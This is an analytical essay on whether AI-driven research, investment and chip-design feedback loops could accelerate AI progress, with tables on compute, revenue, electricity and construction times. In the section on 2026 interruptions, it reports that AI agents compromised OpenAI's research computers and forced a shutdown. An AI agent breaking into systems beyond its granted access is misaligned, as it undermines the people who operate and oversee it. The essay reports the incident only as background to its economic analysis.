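Suppose agents can reach 30 per cent of the apples and work ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

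| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

Agents lead at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about 3.4. Running the agents for twice as long yields less than twice the gain, because they return to areas where they have already found all the easy improvements. A company should spend the first 1.35 on agents and the rest on people, because beyond that point agents find easy improvements no faster than people find improvements of any difficulty.

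Each new generation of models can find improvements that the previous one could not, so it brings another burst of easy gains before progress levels off. The result is a series of jumps rather than a lasting acceleration, although frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth trend. The process can also sustain itself if there are enough improvements just beyond the models' current ability that finding them raises that ability by more than the last step did.

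METR estimated agents' expenditure horizons on the speedrun, meaning the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, far less than METR spent on the agents. The gains were also a little smaller than they looked, since the project's maintainer would have accepted only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes. Better use of experiments would have made the gains cheaper, but METR thought it unlikely to make them much larger, which suggests that these agents were limited more by their ideas than by their budget.

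The test has two important limitations. It measured agents working alone, whereas most of the speedup inside AI companies comes from people who work with agents. It also used models from before the autumn of 2026, and the theory implies that stronger models can make gains that these missed. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that progress depends only on thinking. A shortage of chips would therefore be an additional limit, and buying more chips would not remove the one they describe.

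### Steps that have to wait for one another

Some delays remain even with enough chips and good ideas. Training is a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the previous one, so a company can't do them all at once. It can speed up each update by using more chips, but only up to a point, and if its supply is fixed, the extra chips must be taken from experiments.

Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a shorter run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Training runs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, companies will need to add chips faster to maintain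 the same growth.

A full cycle includes experiments, training, evaluation and deployment, and it can take longer than the time between releases. Suppose experiments for a new model take two months, its main training run takes four, and further training, tests and release take another two. The cycle then takes eight months, but a company can still release a model every two months by starting a new one every two months. When a model comes out, the first model whose whole design it can influence is the fourth after it, because work on the next three has already begun.

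Companies can get some of the benefit sooner, because they often use a model internally before releasing it, and it can help with the later training stages of models already in progress. Some improvements, such as Cursor's five-hour updates, don't need a new main training run. Post-training and the software around a model can therefore improve in quick cycles, while changes to the model's basic design have to wait for the next long run.

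### Three interruptions in 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research computers, and it temporarily shut down the service in which it trained models. The service came back with tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release paused for two weeks. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Most of the computing power that the Astra models used during this period went to testing the new safety and security measures.

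On 7 August, early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict Astra to more secure computers. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

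The July shutdown left chips without their usual work because it affected a service that many projects shared. The August rule applied to one class of models, so researchers could switch to others. A limit on a single model may therefore do little to reduce a company's total research. But the 85 per cent figure counts chips and doesn't measure what the research discovered, and work on older models may have been much less useful. The figure also covers one week of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, not all its research.

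In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

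The gap between six weeks and 2 to 3 days is plausible if research continues during the wait and rival companies don't slow down. A later run can also use methods that weren't ready at the original date. But the estimate is a forecast from a model, made before the delay ended, so it can't confirm that model's assumptions. We can infer little from it about a longer pause, a pause by every company, or a pause that stops experiments as well. The value of the delay also depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which a count of days lost doesn't measure.

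A new American rule restricts the Chinese company Moonshot's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast.

This suggests that Moonshot, which is only a few months behind the leaders, doesn't expect clever research to make up for missing chips. But its prediction is untested, and the company has an interest in keeping its access to chips. Moonshot would also lose chips for experiments, training and serving users at the same time, so even if the gap did double, that would not show how much of the slowdown came from running fewer experiments.

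## Money, chips and electricity

The law bars Moonshot from buying some chips. Other AI companies are limited more by how many chips they can afford and how quickly those chips can be made and powered. Better AI brings in revenue and attracts investors, and AI companies spend that money on chips, electricity and data to build better AI. OpenAI calls this cycle a flywheel. It is slower than the research loop because it depends on factories and power lines, but it can supply computing power that research alone can't.

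### What customers pay

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Most of its growth comes from customers who pay by use. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year, usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion from a year earlier and subscription revenue by $6.5 billion.

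This revenue nearly covered the company's running costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that the third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting effect, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value with the company.

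OpenAI is further from covering its costs. *The Next Web* reported in November that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

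### What investors advance

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. That sale and a private one raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)), 3.6 times what customers had paid it in nine months. With the $132 billion it held at the end of September, Anthropic had about $250 billion, before subtracting its autumn spending.

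Anthropic has promised to spend much more than that, $895 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay the roughly $70 billion due within a year, but paying the rest depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

Some of the investors are also suppliers. The private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier deal in which the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI rights to buy AMD shares as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. Such deals let a supplier share the risk of building ahead of demand. But if a supplier buys shares in an AI company and the company spends that money on the supplier's chips, the supplier has partly paid for its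 own sales, so the orders are weaker evidence that customers want the product.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the leading companies rely on investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, to fund most of their spending. This makes the loop faster, because a promising model can attract money before it earns any, but also fragile. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. By November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion. Selling the same number of shares at the lower valuation would raise 45 per cent less, even though the models had not got worse.

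A rough calculation suggests that the investment loop could matter a great deal. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while leading models have gained about 14 ECI points a year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 8 per cent (ln 3 / 14 = 0.078). If training budgets grew as fast as revenue, this would add 0.078 × 6.5 = 0.51 to the research loop's estimated gain of 0.56, for a total just above the threshold of one. But revenue also grows because more people discover existing models. If better models caused only half the growth, the total would be about 0.81. The loops together may therefore be close to the threshold, but these figures don't establish whether they are above or below it.

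### How long computing can outgrow revenue

The world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Assuming each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, spending has to grow 3.3 / 1.4 = 2.36-fold a year to keep pace. A company whose revenue grows faster than that can pay for its share indefinitely. If revenue grows more slowly, computing takes up a rising share of it, and investors have to cover the difference.

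Anthropic's figures give a starting point. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, over the first nine months of 2026, which implies that they reached about $18.8 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Suppose investors tolerate computing costs of up to twice revenue and then refuse to pay more. The number of years until that point is

ln(2 / 0.56) / ln(growth of spending / growth of revenue)

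| Revenue growth per year | Years left if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much each year | Years left if computing gets no cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | No limit | 13.3 |
| 2-fold | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.9 | 1.2 |

More generous investors would make little difference. If they tolerated costs of four times revenue instead of two, a company with 1.5-fold growth would gain about a year and a half.

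Anthropic's revenue is still growing faster than the 24 per cent a quarter needed to match 2.36-fold annual growth in spending. It rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, which would be 4.7-fold over a year. But Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) notes that it rose 144 per cent in the second quarter, and another slowdown of that size would take growth well below 24 per cent. OpenAI's revenue is already growing too slowly if it really was flat for two months.

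When funding runs short, growth in computing power slows to what revenue can support. If revenue grows 1.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, a company could still expand its computing power 2.1-fold a year.

### The limit set by the whole economy

Revenue growth is limited because customers can't spend more than the economy produces. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration, since productivity may grow too slowly to keep paying for the investment.

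World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending on AI computing were $1 trillion now and grew 2.36-fold annually, it would reach a tenth of world output in 2.9 years and all of it in 5.6. Starting at $500 billion would delay both dates by only ten months. If AI made the world economy grow by 10 per cent a year, spending would reach a tenth of output only about four months later than in an economy that didn't grow.

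This limit slows the growth of computing power but doesn't stop it. Once AI computing takes the largest share of economic output that people will give it, spending on it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 3 per cent a year and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing every year, computing power would still grow about 1.44-fold a year. To escape the limit, AI would have to make the economy grow several times faster than it ever has, or make computing much cheaper.

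### AI that designs the next chip

Using AI to design better chips can make computing cheaper. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models. The gain was up to 14 per cent in a combined measure of power use, speed and area. OpenAI described this as about a year of progress in less than five months, and AMD has already sent some of the changes for manufacturing. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the results "fantastic" in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*

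The method is much like program search. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* explains that engineers describe a circuit in code, and the model rewrites the code without changing what the circuit does. Standard design software then checks that the new circuit works correctly and measures its size and timing. Chip designs can therefore be scored fairly easily and exactly, unlike the results of most physical research.

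In July, AMD (2026) said that OpenAI's needs had influenced its MI400 chips and were starting to influence the next generation, MI500. Since early 2025, OpenAI had also been using its models to work on Jalapeño, its own chip for running trained models. The models shrank the logic in one of Jalapeño's main calculating units by 13 per cent and in the other by 10 per cent, and both reductions were confirmed in the finished chip.

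These figures apply to individual blocks of circuitry. If the improved blocks cover a third of a chip and shrink by 13 per cent, the whole chip shrinks by about 4 per cent, and a factory can cut about 4.5 per cent more chips from the same silicon. The supply of computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so it increases by 4.5 per cent in about two weeks. A better overall design could bring much larger gains. The consultancy Jon Peddie Research cites tests in which Jalapeño did more work per watt than rival chips in nearly every case, but people and AI designed it together, so the tests don't show how much AI contributed.

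AI may also shorten the design cycle. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about nine months from the first circuit code to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Jon Peddie Research gives 16 months, probably counting from an earlier start. Either would be fast, since custom AI chips normally take several years, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. But a company benefits from a new chip only after installing it, and when OpenAI (2025) announced its partnership with the chip company Broadcom, it expected to install the chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that.

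Forethought estimates about a 65 per cent chance that a loop through chip technology alone would accelerate once AI does all the design work. It starts from a past return to research of about 5, then lowers this to 3 by counting only the thinking, which makes up 60 per cent of research inputs. Better chips can also run smarter models, which roughly doubles the return to 6. Forethought then reduces it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. The last two steps are guesses, but the return would have to fall a long way to drop below one, the level needed for acceleration.

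### AI and robots that build chip factories

Existing factories can make chips with a better design, but producing many more chips eventually requires new factories, new power plants and the machines that equip them. Forethought imagines robots doing all this work. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, production grows exponentially without any new inventions. Any improvement in the robots' technology then makes growth accelerate. Forethought considers this loop the most likely of the three to accelerate by itself, with a probability of about 80 per cent.

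Forethought compares the loop to the growth of the human population. More people grew more food, but they also invented better ways to grow it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

Forethought gives no construction times, although they make a large difference. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. The table's times for making a chip and building a power plant are typical industry figures.

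| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Designing a chip, from first code to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually longer |
| Making and packaging the chip | 4 to 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a gas-fired power plant, once the turbines arrive | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a chip factory | About 3.5 years in Arizona |
| Building a transmission line | 4 to 8 years |

Suppose robots could copy the whole system, from mines to chip factories, in four years. Production would double every four years, whereas AI computing power now doubles every seven months. Computing power is growing this fast because chip makers are improving their designs and a growing share of the economy's money, factory space and electricity goes to AI. That share can't keep growing forever. The robots' doubling time would fall to seven months after about 17 years if each copy took 20 per cent less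 time than the last, or after seven years if each took half as long.

Even if Forethought is right that this loop would accelerate, the loop could add little for a decade. Robots could shorten the time needed to build the first copy by working day and night and building many parts at once. But some steps have to wait for others, as in Trammell's example of the robot factory, and more robots wouldn't make concrete set faster.

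### Packaging, memory, power and sites

Some shortages affect computing growth long before robots could build factories. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) names shortages of advanced packaging, memory, power equipment and grid connections.

Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory on a common base. An AI chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits the number of finished chips. If packaging capacity grew by 60 per cent a year, the number of chips could grow no faster, even with unlimited processors. Each packaged chip would then have to become about twice as powerful every year to keep total computing power growing 3.3-fold a year. An AI that designs smaller circuits can help make each chip more powerful, but it doesn't increase the supply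 of memory.

Electricity may be an even tighter limit. The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, or roughly 390 terawatt-hours. If they used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, their consumption would grow about 1.37-fold a year. If chips also did 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity each year, AI computing would grow about 1.9-fold a year, far below 3.3-fold. If AI facilities used only 50 terawatt-hours in 2025, computing would still grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Either the IEA's projection is too low, or chips will become efficient much faster than assumed, or computing growth will slow substantially before 2030.

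OpenAI has agreed to install 10 gigawatts of chips with Broadcom and 6 gigawatts with AMD. Running at full power all year, these would use 140 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects from all data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects that companies will never build some of them.

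Local opposition has also stopped some data-centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*, which found that companies cancelled at least 20 American projects after local resistance in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That $85 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments, and a company can often build somewhere else. Opposition would limit construction much more if it spread from individual towns to whole states or countries.

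These limits mostly slow growth, since manufacturers can add packaging lines, memory factories and transformers, and utilities can extend the grid. But if a data centre waits three years for a grid connection, its chips may be out of date before they run. The physics of today's chips could be a more lasting limit. Forethought notes that experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits, which more factories can't remove. A new kind of chip might overcome them, but nobody can plan when it will be invented.

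The two loops also compete for computing capacity when it is scarce. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter customers wanted more than it had. It bought $5 billion worth of short-term capacity, at a much higher price than in its long-term contracts. A company that can't buy extra chips has to choose between serving customers, which pays for future chips, and running experiments, which improve the next model.

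### Whether software can carry on without more hardware

Supporters of a software-only acceleration reply that these limits don't have to stop progress. They argue that a better training method makes a company's existing chips more productive within weeks, without new construction. In Burtsev's model, too, physical limits can restrict how much AI a company can run without changing whether its research loop amplifies improvements.

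Cunningham and colleagues, however, warn that algorithmic progress may itself need growing computing power. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast software would improve without more electricity. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a hundredfold if efficiency tripled each year (the usual estimate) or grew 1.5-fold a year (the estimate for small training runs).

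| Growth in computing power per year | Years if efficiency triples annually | Years if efficiency grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold, as now | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.9-fold, limited by electricity | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| None | 4.2 | 11.4 |

If efficiency kept tripling every year, an electricity shortage would delay the hundredfold increase by about seven months, and a complete stop in chip supply would only double the time it takes, from two years to about four. If efficiency growth fell to 1.5-fold a year because companies could no longer scale up, a complete stop in chip supply would lengthen that time to more than 11 years.

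Neither column allows for a software loop that speeds up. If that loop's gain rose above one, shortages of chips and electricity would delay the acceleration but might not prevent it. More efficient software might not ease those shortages, because the chips it frees may go straight to serving customers. OpenAI says that usage rose after it cut the prices of its cheaper models.
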